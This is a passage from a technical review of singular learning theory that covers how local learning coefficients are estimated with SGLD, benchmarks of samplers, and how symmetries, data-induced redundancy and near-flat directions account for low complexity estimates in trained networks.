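Here L_n is the average negative log-likelihood on n examples, and E is an average over randomly sampled parameters w. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favours parameters with low loss.

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of parameters with K close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling with weight e^(−nβK) then gives K a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ recovers λ. For example, if K = w², then w has variance 1/(2nβ), so the average of K is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2. If the multiplicity m is above one, the estimate falls below λ by about (m − 1)/log(nβ).

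In practice the calculation has four steps.

1. Choose w*, usually the parameter that training found. This uses the training data twice, but Lau and colleagues saw no harm from it in their experiments.
2. Keep the samples near w* by giving each w the weight exp(−nβL_n(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²). The second part is a localising Gaussian prior, which acts like a spring of strength γ.
3. Draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes w by

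   (η/2)·[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η·ξ,

   where L_B is the loss on a small batch of examples, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient pulls towards low loss, the spring pulls towards w*, and the noise makes the parameter explore.
4. Discard the early steps, average the losses of the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The usual choice is β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that the corresponding estimator without the spring is asymptotically unbiased at this value. With a million examples, β is 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000, so an LLC of 50 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.0007. The random error from the data is about √(λ/(2 log n)), or 1.3 here. Chen and Murfet point out that the theorem also allows any fixed multiple of 1/log n, and that researchers often use other values because the sampler works better with them.

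Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the spring term leaves the coefficient equal to the LLC, under conditions on γ that they do not yet know. SGLD has also not been proved to converge here, because existing theorems require the gradient to grow at most linearly far from the origin. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient therefore grows too fast for the theorems to apply when the network has more than one layer.

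The estimate can also fail badly if w* is not a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that λ̂ is −100 for an exactly linear loss with nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 and a slope of 0.001. In 2019, Imai proposed an alternative that uses the variance of the sampled losses, (nβ)²·Var(L_n(w)), which also equals λ under the gamma distribution and doesn't require the loss at w*. On the same linear loss it gives +100, so the slope still affects it. Noise from the small batches also affects it. In Cai's experiments with a small network on MNIST, that noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at one checkpoint. Cai subtracts the noise by evaluating each sampled parameter on several batches.

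### Testing the samplers on deep linear networks

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that without known values of λ, it is hard to tell whether SGLD has converged. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) checked SGLD against a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers agreed almost exactly for 100 to 100,000 examples. With suitable preconditioning, rescaling the ReLU weights did not change the estimate. They also compared estimates for deep linear networks with the exact global λ, but the global λ is only a lower bound on the LLC at the parameter they sampled around.

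Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses the exact LLC at each point. All layers of a network have the same width, and the target is a linear map. The benchmark includes two kinds of optimal parameter:

- **Special parameters** are the most degenerate solutions, where the LLC equals the global λ from Aoyagi's formula. The networks come in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters. The largest class has 2 to 40 layers of width 500 to 3,000.
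- **Generic parameters** are randomly generated solutions, usually less degenerate. Finding their exact LLC means solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits the networks to about 10,000 parameters, with 2 to 5 layers of width 5 to 50.

For each setting, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 problems with a million examples each. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per problem with γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. They compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp preconditioning divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its gradient size, and the Adam-like sampler also averages the gradients over time. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum.

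On the small networks, where both kinds of parameter are available, the results were:

| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Underestimates the LLC | Accurate |
| RMSProp, Adam-like | Little overestimation | Systematic overestimation |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate and more precise |

The momentum samplers did best on these networks. All five samplers gave more variable estimates at special parameters than at generic ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high.

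The ranking of the samplers changed with network size. On networks with a million parameters or more, which were tested only at special parameters, RMSProp and the Adam-like sampler were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less variance, and more often put the LLCs of different networks in the correct order. SGLD could reach an average error near zero, but only at step sizes where many runs diverged.

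Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to many times d/2, the maximum possible value, whereas the Adam-like sampler's estimates worsen gradually. RMSProp also gave more consistent curves than SGLD for an attention head in a small language model, where the true LLC is unknown. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the same kind of preconditioning for its transformer estimates.

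These biases affect how the reduction is divided among the kinds of redundancy. SGLD overestimates the reduction at the most degenerate points, while the adaptive samplers underestimate it at ordinary ones. In the MNIST example, even a 1% error in λ is 3,177, six times the contribution of the ReLU rescalings. Subtracting an estimated LLC from d/2 therefore can't detect the rescalings, and counting them is far more reliable.

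The benchmark also doesn't test the samplers on redundancy that produces higher-order directions along a smooth optimal set, such as the line of duplicate tanh units. Because deep linear networks are only mildly singular, their higher-order directions occur only where the optimal set is itself singular.

### Measuring the order of one direction

An LLC estimate is a single number for the whole network or a chosen part of it. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) examines individual directions instead. The method first uses the spread of a layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs to look for a direction that the network hardly uses. It then moves the trained parameters a distance t along this direction and records the Fisher information. The slope of the Fisher information against t on a log-log plot gives the order k, by the power law described earlier. The method does not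 require sampling from the posterior.

The method recovered orders 2, 3 and 4 for artificially disabled units with GELU, squared ReLU and cubed ReLU activations, respectively. In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, it gave orders of 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07, close to the theoretical values of 3, 4 and 5.

The order doesn't directly give the unit's contribution to λ. For a GELU unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a, both near zero, K is comparable to (ab)². Along the line a = b = t, K rises as t⁴, so k = 2. The coefficient is 1/4 on that line but 1/2 for the pair of weights. For squared ReLU, K is comparable to a²b⁴, and the coefficient is 1/6 on the line and 1/4 for the pair. Shirodkar notes that finding a global value also requires knowing how the sets of optimal parameters cross.

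Measuring along a straight line also causes errors when a flat direction is curved, because the line leaves the optimal set. As a result, the rotation symmetry between query and key matrices gives the same slope as a disabled GELU unit. Shirodkar distinguishes the two by the size of the Fisher information, which is far lower for the symmetry.

### Directions with tiny curvature

A direction with very small curvature can look flat, or flatter than quadratic, at any realistic number of examples. Take

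K = δx² + x⁴

with a small positive δ. This is the earlier example from Bushnaq and colleagues with δ in place of c², so the exact λ is 1/2, but the fourth power dominates when K is well above 2δ². Sampling at inverse temperature β mostly visits parameters with K up to about 1/(nβ), so the quadratic term becomes important once nβ is around 1/δ².

The whole transition depends on one combination of the variables. Substituting x = y/(nβ)^(1/4) turns nβK into s·y² + y⁴, with s = δ√(nβ). Integration by parts then gives the expected estimate, leaving out the spring:

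1/4 + (s/2)·E[y²],

where E averages over y with weight e^(−sy²−y⁴). This rises from 1/4 at s = 0 towards 1/2 for large s and is halfway, at 3/8, when nβ ≈ 1.2/δ². For δ = 0.01 and β = 1/log n, the values are:

| nβ | Examples n | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 117,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 million | 0.49 |

The change spans more than four orders of magnitude in n. Making δ ten times smaller multiplies the nβ required by 100. For δ = 0.001, the halfway point is at about 20 million examples. For the Bayesian posterior, where β = 1, the halfway point is at n ≈ 1.2/δ², or 1.2 million examples for the same δ.

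Measuring the order of the direction is not enough to determine its contribution to the learning coefficient. In a simple model with this K, the Fisher information is 2δ + 8x², which is nearly constant very close to the optimum and rises as x² further out. Shirodkar's method fits the rising part and treats the constant part as contamination from other directions, so it would give order 2 and a coefficient of 1/4.

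The spring can hide curvature even when K is exactly quadratic. For K = ½hx², the expected estimate is

½·nβh/(nβh + γ).

With a million examples and a spring strength of γ = 1, a direction with curvature h = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ adds 1/4 to the estimate, the same as a fourth-power direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports this problem in an eight-dimensional set of weight changes, where the learning coefficient should be 4 for a regular minimum and 2 for a purely fourth-power one. The spring outweighed the very small curvature, so the absolute estimate could not distinguish the two cases.

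If the rank r counts every nonzero curvature, λ̂ can fall below r/2, which is impossible for the exact LLC. A fairer comparison replaces r/2 with the sum of ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) over all the Hessian's eigenvalues h. The estimator would give this sum if K were exactly quadratic, so a difference from it points to higher-order terms or sampling error.

### Whether near-degeneracy should count

On the strict view, only exact degeneracy lowers λ. Watanabe's theorem concerns the limit of large n, where every direction with positive curvature eventually adds 1/2 to λ and a small δ changes only the constant term of the free energy. A trained unit that is almost idle, or almost a duplicate, would therefore not lower λ. Taking the limit also makes λ independent of how the parameters are written, whereas the volume V(ε) at any fixed ε does depend on it.

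The argument for the opposing view is that data sets are finite. Suppose δ is 10⁻⁴ and n is a million. With a uniform prior of density one, the direction x adds about 2.9 nats to the free energy. The leading term for a fourth-power direction, ¼ log n, is 3.5 nats, while the leading term for a quadratic direction, ½ log n, is 6.9. The exact exponent describes this direction well only beyond about 100 million examples. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues define their coefficient at a chosen tolerance. Chen and Murfet argue that because LLC estimates are insensitive to weak patterns, they can also be reliable at parameters that are not exact minima.

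These views concern different questions, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them. The exact λ describes the model in the limit, while the coefficient at a given n describes how quickly the penalty grows with that much data. The coefficient at a given n is usually more relevant for explaining a trained network, but it has a definite meaning only when n, β and γ are specified. Exactly flat directions contribute zero at every scale, so their contribution is the same under both views.

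An estimate that rises with nβ can have three causes. One is a direction that is only nearly flat, whose contribution grows with nβ. Between nβ = 100 and nβ = 1,000,000, the estimate for the direction with δ = 0.01 rises by 0.23. Another is a multiplicity above one, and over the same range the correction for m = 2 alone produces a rise of about 0.14. The third is the spring, which adds a further rise for weakly curved directions. Separating these causes requires some knowledge of the shape of K as well as varying β.

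## Which kinds dominate in trained networks

Architectural symmetries explain little of why trained networks have low LLC estimates. In most of the networks below, they lower the learning coefficient by less than 1% of d/2. The measurements suggest that the estimates are low because of weight changes that hardly affect the outputs on the data, though many of these changes are not exactly redundant. How much idle and duplicate units contribute is less clear and probably depends on whether training penalises large weights.

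### What the architecture can account for

The table gives the number of continuous symmetries, g, for several networks on which researchers have measured the LLC or a related quantity. In ordinary cases each symmetry lowers λ by 1/2, so the symmetries remove a fraction g/d of d/2.

| Network | Parameters d | Symmetries g | g/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100-100-100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| ReLU, 10-20-10 | 430 | 20 | 4.7% |
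| Squared activation, 106-1,024-53 | 162,816 | 1,024 | 0.6% |
| ReLU, 784-160-160-10 | 152,970 | 320 | 0.2% |
| ResNet18 | about 11 million | under 10,000 | under 0.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | about 34 million at most | 0.5% at most |

ResNet18 has 4,800 channels with batch normalisation, and each contributes one or two directions. Pythia 6.9B is a language model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Each head has 128 dimensions and contributes at most 2 × 128² directions, but its position encoding removes some of them.

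LLC estimates for linear networks can be compared with exact values. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, and estimated the LLC for 20 values of r. The estimates closely followed 87.3r − 0.43r². The exact value is 100r − r²/2 when the target has rank r, because changing the basis between the layers gives r² dimensions of symmetry.

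| r | d/2 | Exact λ, (d − g)/2 | Fitted LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 | 831 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 3,295 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,444 |

The fitted values, which leave out any constant term, are 11% to 13% too low. Sampling error or the spring could explain a gap of that size. At r = 100, the symmetries account for a reduction of 5,000 and about 560 remains unexplained, so symmetries dominate in this network. They can dominate because the network has no nonlinear activation between its two matrices. Adding one would leave at most one rescaling per hidden unit.

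No similar comparison is possible for the two largest networks in the table. Lau and colleagues point out that they cannot calibrate their ResNet18 estimates because nobody knows the true values. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* notes the same problem for large transformers. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, says on the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he thinks the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, and that he puts more trust in how they change. Subtracting such an estimate from d/2 would therefore give a gap that looks precise but has little meaning. Whatever the true gap is in ResNet18, symmetries account for less than 0.1% of d/2, so any further reduction has another cause.

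### Low estimates without exact redundancy

An estimate of λ can fall well below d/2 even in a model with no redundancy. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs restricted to a range such as −1 to 1 or −0.5 to 0.5. A polynomial of degree D has D + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients give different functions, so the exact λ is (D + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lowest for the narrowest range.

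Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials become identical when the inputs are restricted can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. Two other causes are likelier. First, 500 points cannot determine more than 500 coefficients, so the coefficients of the larger models could change in some directions without affecting the fit to the sample. Second, high powers of small numbers are tiny. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises K by only about 10⁻¹⁴. That coefficient contributes fully to the exact λ, but its effect is too small to show up in any realistic estimate.

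Trained networks may have many directions like this one. They would give a low estimate without any symmetry, idle unit or duplicate.

The trend in another of Lakkapragada's experiments is easy to overinterpret. The experiment used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The inputs had 100 coordinates but filled only an r-dimensional subspace, and the narrow layer had r units. The estimated LLC rose almost exactly linearly with r.

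Simple counting predicts most of this. Raising r by one adds 256 weights around the narrow layer. It also gives the data one more dimension, which makes 128 previously free first-layer weights matter. If K is quadratic in all of these directions, λ rises by 192 at each step, before subtracting any changes of basis at the narrow layer. The extra data dimension accounts for 64 of the 192.

### Estimates that move while the symmetries stay fixed

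The architecture determines g, so if the LLC estimate changes while the architecture stays the same, the change must come from something other than g. The exception is at special parameters where the symmetry directions are no longer independent.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so differences in training fit do not explain the pattern. They repeated each training configuration with five random seeds and kept the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison.

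A change in weight size alone could produce such a result. In a layer with batch normalisation, doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature by four. With a spring of fixed strength, the estimate falls even though the exact λ does not. Large learning rates tend to produce larger weights, so this may explain part of the effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because penalising large weights also lowered the estimate, whereas smaller weights should have raised it.

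Language models show changes of this kind within a single training run. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the LLC through training in two settings and uses its changes to divide training into stages. Most of the stages coincide with shifts in the model's internal structure and behaviour. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes four or five stages in a language model with about three million parameters, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. He says preliminary results for GPT-2 small look similar.

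These changes show that something other than the fixed symmetries affects the estimate, but not what it is. While the loss is still falling, the parameter isn't at a minimum, so the estimate mixes degeneracy with slope. The estimate also falls when the curvature in some direction shrinks without reaching zero.

Grokking removes part of this difficulty. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but only much later, and rather suddenly, gets new examples right. The network already fits the training data almost perfectly before this change, so LLC estimates from before and after it can be compared at almost equal training loss.

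Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Their main example uses p = 53 and a network with 1,024 hidden units that square their input. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while training accuracy hardly changed.

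They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the total curvature of the loss. The trace followed the LLC estimate until the end of the transition, then began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling. The later fall in the LLC estimate must therefore have come from curvature becoming concentrated in fewer directions or from a change in the higher-order terms, rather than from a general flattening of the loss.

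### What limits the rank in the grokking network

Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for the LLC of the network that has learned to generalise. With K hidden units it is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each unit has 3p weights, and the formula subtracts one per unit for the rescaling symmetry. For the main example, this gives 80,896, compared with d/2 = 81,408. The formula assumes a typical solution that uses every unit, and inputs varied enough to determine the function completely.

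The second assumption fails for modular addition. Each input has 106 coordinates, one block of 53 for each number, and exactly one coordinate in each block equals 1. Adding a constant to all of a unit's weights from the first block and subtracting it from all of its weights from the second leaves every output unchanged. Each unit therefore has one free direction because of the data, in addition to the one from rescaling.

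The small number of possible inputs has a much larger effect. There are 53² = 2,809 pairs of numbers and 53 outputs for each, so the Jacobian rank r is at most 148,877, below the 161,792 that the formula implies. The limit is lower for the training data, because Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs, which give only about 59,500 outputs. More than 103,000 of the network's 162,816 directions therefore have no first-order effect on any training output, and rescalings make up 1% of these directions.

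Their LLC estimates use only the training data, so this limit applies to them and makes the results on width harder to interpret. For a fixed p, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which they take as a sign that a wider network is more than a small solution with redundant neurons added. But an idle unit with zero outgoing weights can still add as much as p/2 = 26.5 to λ, compared with 79 for a unit in full use according to the formula. The LLC could therefore rise linearly with width even if every added unit were idle, with about a third of the slope.

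Knowing the slope precisely would settle this, but Cullen and colleagues trust their absolute values only up to an unknown scale. They used nβ = 30 and a spring of strength γ = 5, so a quadratic direction contributes at least half its proper amount only if its curvature is at least 1/6. For p = 53, the rank on the training pairs reaches its limit at about 380 hidden units. Any growth in the estimate beyond that width must come from higher-order terms or from stronger curvature in directions that already contributed.

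The formulas also don't explain why the LLC falls during grokking, so the evidence for the fall is experimental. For the early, memorising phase, Cullen and colleagues treat the incoming weights as frozen and obtain an LLC of at most pK/2 = 27,136. This is lower than the 80,896 for the later phase, even though the measured LLC falls, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the first leaves out two thirds of the weights.

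Grokking is also sensitive to the training setup. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and only 168 grokked. Among those, networks with a larger drop in estimated free energy tended to transition faster, but the relationship was weak.

### Jacobian ranks during training

The Jacobian rank gives more direct evidence because it doesn't require sampling from a posterior. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) measured two versions of it for networks trained on MNIST. The batch functional dimension, r, is the rank on a fixed set of images. The full functional dimension, r₀, is the rank when the inputs need not look like digits.

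During training, the batch functional dimension fell while the full functional dimension stayed close to the number of parameters. The rank was low on both training and test images, so memorising particular examples does not fully explain the reduction. Permutations and rescalings change neither number.

An idle unit, an exact duplicate or a unit that never switches on also lowers the full functional dimension. Since that number stayed high, these kinds of redundancy must have been fairly rare. The growth was in (r₀ − r)/2, the term that measures redundancy due to the data.

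Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also prove that, apart from a set of parameters with zero volume, the rank on a fixed set of inputs depends only on the activation pattern, the record of which units are on for which inputs. Training can therefore lower the rank only by changing that pattern. This fits the kinds of data redundancy described earlier, such as ReLU units that are always on, always off or synchronized on the data.

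In further experiments with artificially more complex data, the batch functional dimension rose with the difficulty of the task and could reach its maximum for corrupted or highly random inputs. Redundancy from a symmetry of the architecture would not vary with the data in this way.

However, the rank does not depend on how strongly a direction is curved, so it can leave out most of what makes an LLC estimate low.

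### How many directions the learned function needs

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) ranks directions in parameter space by how much they affect the network's outputs. The ranking comes from the Hessian of Bushnaq and colleagues' loss, which takes the trained network's own outputs as the target.

They then rebuild the network from a reference point, such as all weights set to zero, by restoring only the part of the trained parameters that lies along the k most influential directions. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs within a chosen tolerance.

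The main experiment uses a task of known complexity. A random "teacher" network with 10 inputs, 10 ReLU units and 10 outputs generates the data, and "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden units learn to imitate it. Each student trains on 2,048 examples, with five independent problems for each width. Each additional hidden unit adds 21 parameters (10 incoming weights, a bias and 10 outgoing weights).

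While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added unit raised the recovery rank by 10.8 on average. Beyond the teacher's width, each added unit raised it by only 1.7. Matveev and colleagues estimated from the data that the growth slows at a width of 9.5 units, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3. The slowdown appeared at a similar width when they changed the number of inputs or outputs or added noise.

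Rescaling explains one of the 21 directions per unit. Above the teacher's width, the network did not need another 18 or so, and no symmetry of the architecture explains them. They also don't come from inputs confined to a subspace, because the inputs were Gaussian and filled all ten dimensions.

Most of these directions were not exactly flat. With tighter tolerances, such as requiring the rebuilt network to recover 98% of the improvement, the recovery rank kept growing with width and approached the number of directions whose curvature was at least a millionth of the largest. The surplus units had added many directions with weak but nonzero curvature, each of which would contribute 1/2 to the exact λ with enough data.

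The recovery rank is therefore not an estimate of 2λ. It depends on the tolerance and the starting point, and rescaling a ReLU unit changes it even though the function, the Jacobian rank and λ stay the same. Ordering the directions by their effect on the loss, which also accounts for how far training moved along each one, roughly halved the recovery rank. Starting from the initial weights instead of zero weakened the slowdown beyond the teacher's width, but it was still clear.

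The recovery rank showed no such slowdown on MNIST. Matveev and colleagues trained one network per width, each with two equally wide hidden layers. The last two columns of the table give the number of rescalings and the number of directions that the 65 blank pixels leave free.

| Width | Parameters | Test accuracy | Rescalings | Freed by blank pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 26,506 | 95.3% | 64 | 2,080 |
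| 64 | 55,050 | 96.7% | 128 | 4,160 |
| 96 | 85,642 | 97.0% | 192 | 6,240 |
| 128 | 118,282 | 97.1% | 256 | 8,320 |
| 160 | 152,970 | 96.9% | 320 | 10,400 |

The recovery rank remained a small fraction of the parameter count but grew roughly in proportion to it, even though accuracy barely improved beyond width 64. Only the 12,000 most influential directions were computed, and these were enough to reach 92% accuracy at every width. In the widest network, those 12,000 make up less than 8% of all directions. Rescalings and blank pixels together account for 10,720 of the rest, leaving about 130,000 that neither explains.

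That gap depends on a lenient standard, because a simple linear classifier also reaches about 92% accuracy on MNIST. All 12,000 computed directions had clearly nonzero curvature, so the exact rank is higher than 12,000. The experiment shows that most directions matter little for reaching moderate accuracy, but not that λ is below 8% of d/2.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who adjusted only 200 parameters in RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. It is unclear how this relates to the degeneracy of the original model, since the result measures only the change needed for a new task.

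The paper's experiments cover Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measure compressibility by how much a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. Models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. For compression that stored each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This independently supports the changes in the estimates. But rounding all the weights moves the parameter in many directions at once, so it tests the total amount of degeneracy and does little to distinguish between kinds.

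### Idle and duplicate units

Removing parts of a network is a way to look for superfluous units. Matveev and colleagues tried three methods on their students, without further training afterward. One removed the smallest weights, another removed those with the least estimated effect on the outputs, and the third removed whole units. As the students became wider than the teacher, each method had to keep an increasing number of parameters. On MNIST, too, all three kept more parameters than the recovery rank.

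This is good evidence that idle units are not the main form of redundancy, because removing whole units should have revealed them. It is much weaker evidence against duplicates, because none of the methods adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for the removed units.

In a further experiment, Matveev and colleagues allowed for this by recalculating the best outgoing weights for the remaining units after each removal. When they removed whole units, the number of parameters they had to keep no longer grew with the student's width and approached the number in the teacher. With the other two methods, they still had to keep more parameters in wider students. The surplus units were therefore replaceable as long as the others could compensate. They may have been close duplicates, or several units together may have computed the same function as one. The experiment does not distinguish these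 cases, and the recalculation has no direct counterpart for the classification loss they used on MNIST.

Which kinds dominate also depends on the training method. Matveev and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing pushed the weights of an unneeded unit towards zero or merged similar units. Their result may not hold for networks trained with weight decay.

In 2017, before the current LLC work, Emin Orhan and Xaq Pitkow argued that very deep networks are hard to train partly because of the degenerate regions around deactivated, identical or linearly dependent units. They thought skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, help by keeping networks away from these regions. This suggests that architecture affects how often superfluous units occur, so counts from plain networks may not carry over to networks with skip connections.

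The strongest case for duplicates is in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the weights of pairs of units and treats a pair as identical if the squared distance from the nearest symmetric setting is below a threshold, between 0.05 and 0.2 in its experiments. By this measure, two image models trained on ImageNet, with about 80 and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, units were mostly distinct in the early layers and more alike in the later ones.

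They also trained networks with two hidden layers of varying width. With weight decay or noisy small-batch training, the hidden activations stopped spanning more dimensions once the network was wide enough. Ziyin and colleagues conjecture, and prove in a special case, that after such training any two units are either identical or at least a certain distance apart. If so, only a limited number of different units would fit, however wide the layer, because weight decay also keeps the weights within a bounded region.

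If the conjecture is right, duplicates could account for much of the redundancy in very wide networks trained with strong weight decay. The existing measurements do not show this, because activations can span few dimensions even when no two units are identical, and a threshold of 0.05 also includes near-duplicates, which do not lower the exact λ.

Their effective dimension also differs from the learning coefficient and can be lower than 2λ during training. Gradient descent cannot separate identical units, so the network behaves like one with fewer parameters, but a Bayesian learner can separate them. For the two tanh units discussed earlier, gradient descent from identical units has only two parameters to adjust, while 2λ is 2.5 because of the fourth-power direction.

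### Three views on what matters

Researchers disagree about how much symmetry helps explain this. In the AXRP interview, Murfet distinguishes "boring generic symmetries", such as ReLU rescaling, from degeneracy that varies between solutions. He considers symmetry a useful first approximation but not sufficient. The counts above support his distinction, because a symmetry that acts the same way everywhere lowers λ by the same amount for nearly every solution, so it does not lead a Bayesian learner to favor one over another.

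Ziyin and colleagues focus on parameter symmetry, especially the points it leaves fixed, where units coincide or matrices lose rank. They removed the symmetries from a ResNet18 and trained it on CIFAR-10. Its internal representations of images from the same class stayed noticeably different, whereas in an ordinary ResNet18 they become nearly identical by the end of training. This is evidence that symmetry affects the solution reached in training, which is compatible with Murfet's point about λ.

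Ziyin and colleagues also discuss the objections that symmetry usually has an effect only together with weight decay or noise, and that some of the same phenomena may occur without symmetry. Part of the disagreement is about what to call a symmetry. Their list includes the freedom that arises when the inputs span only a subspace, which here counts as redundancy from the data. This wider definition covers more of the evidence from MNIST, but it still excludes directions with small nonzero curvature and duplicates whose outgoing weights differ.

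Matveev and colleagues reject exact redundancy as the standard, arguing that "*exact symmetry is too narrow*" for understanding performance because a direction in parameter space can have almost no effect without being completely free. Their best evidence is from their student networks, where the apparent redundancy shrank as they demanded more precision. Their view is the most convincing of the three for explaining an estimate from a finite data set.

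None of these researchers divides a trained network's LLC among the kinds of redundancy. The closest technique that Murfet describes is the weight-restricted LLC, which freezes all the weights outside one part of the network, such as an attention head, and estimates the LLC of that part alone. It shows which parts change in complexity, but their values do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. For example, in b·ReLU(ax) with a = b = 1, the LLC is 1/2 for each weight alone and also 1/2 for both together. Freezing one weight removes the rescaling symmetry, so neither restricted value reflects it.

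Much of the division could be computed for a small network. For the narrowest MNIST network in the table, the matrix of products between parameter derivatives would take up only about 2.8 gigabytes, and the training set is large enough not to limit the rank. Researchers could therefore compute r and r₀ for this network and compare them with LLC estimates at several values of nβ.
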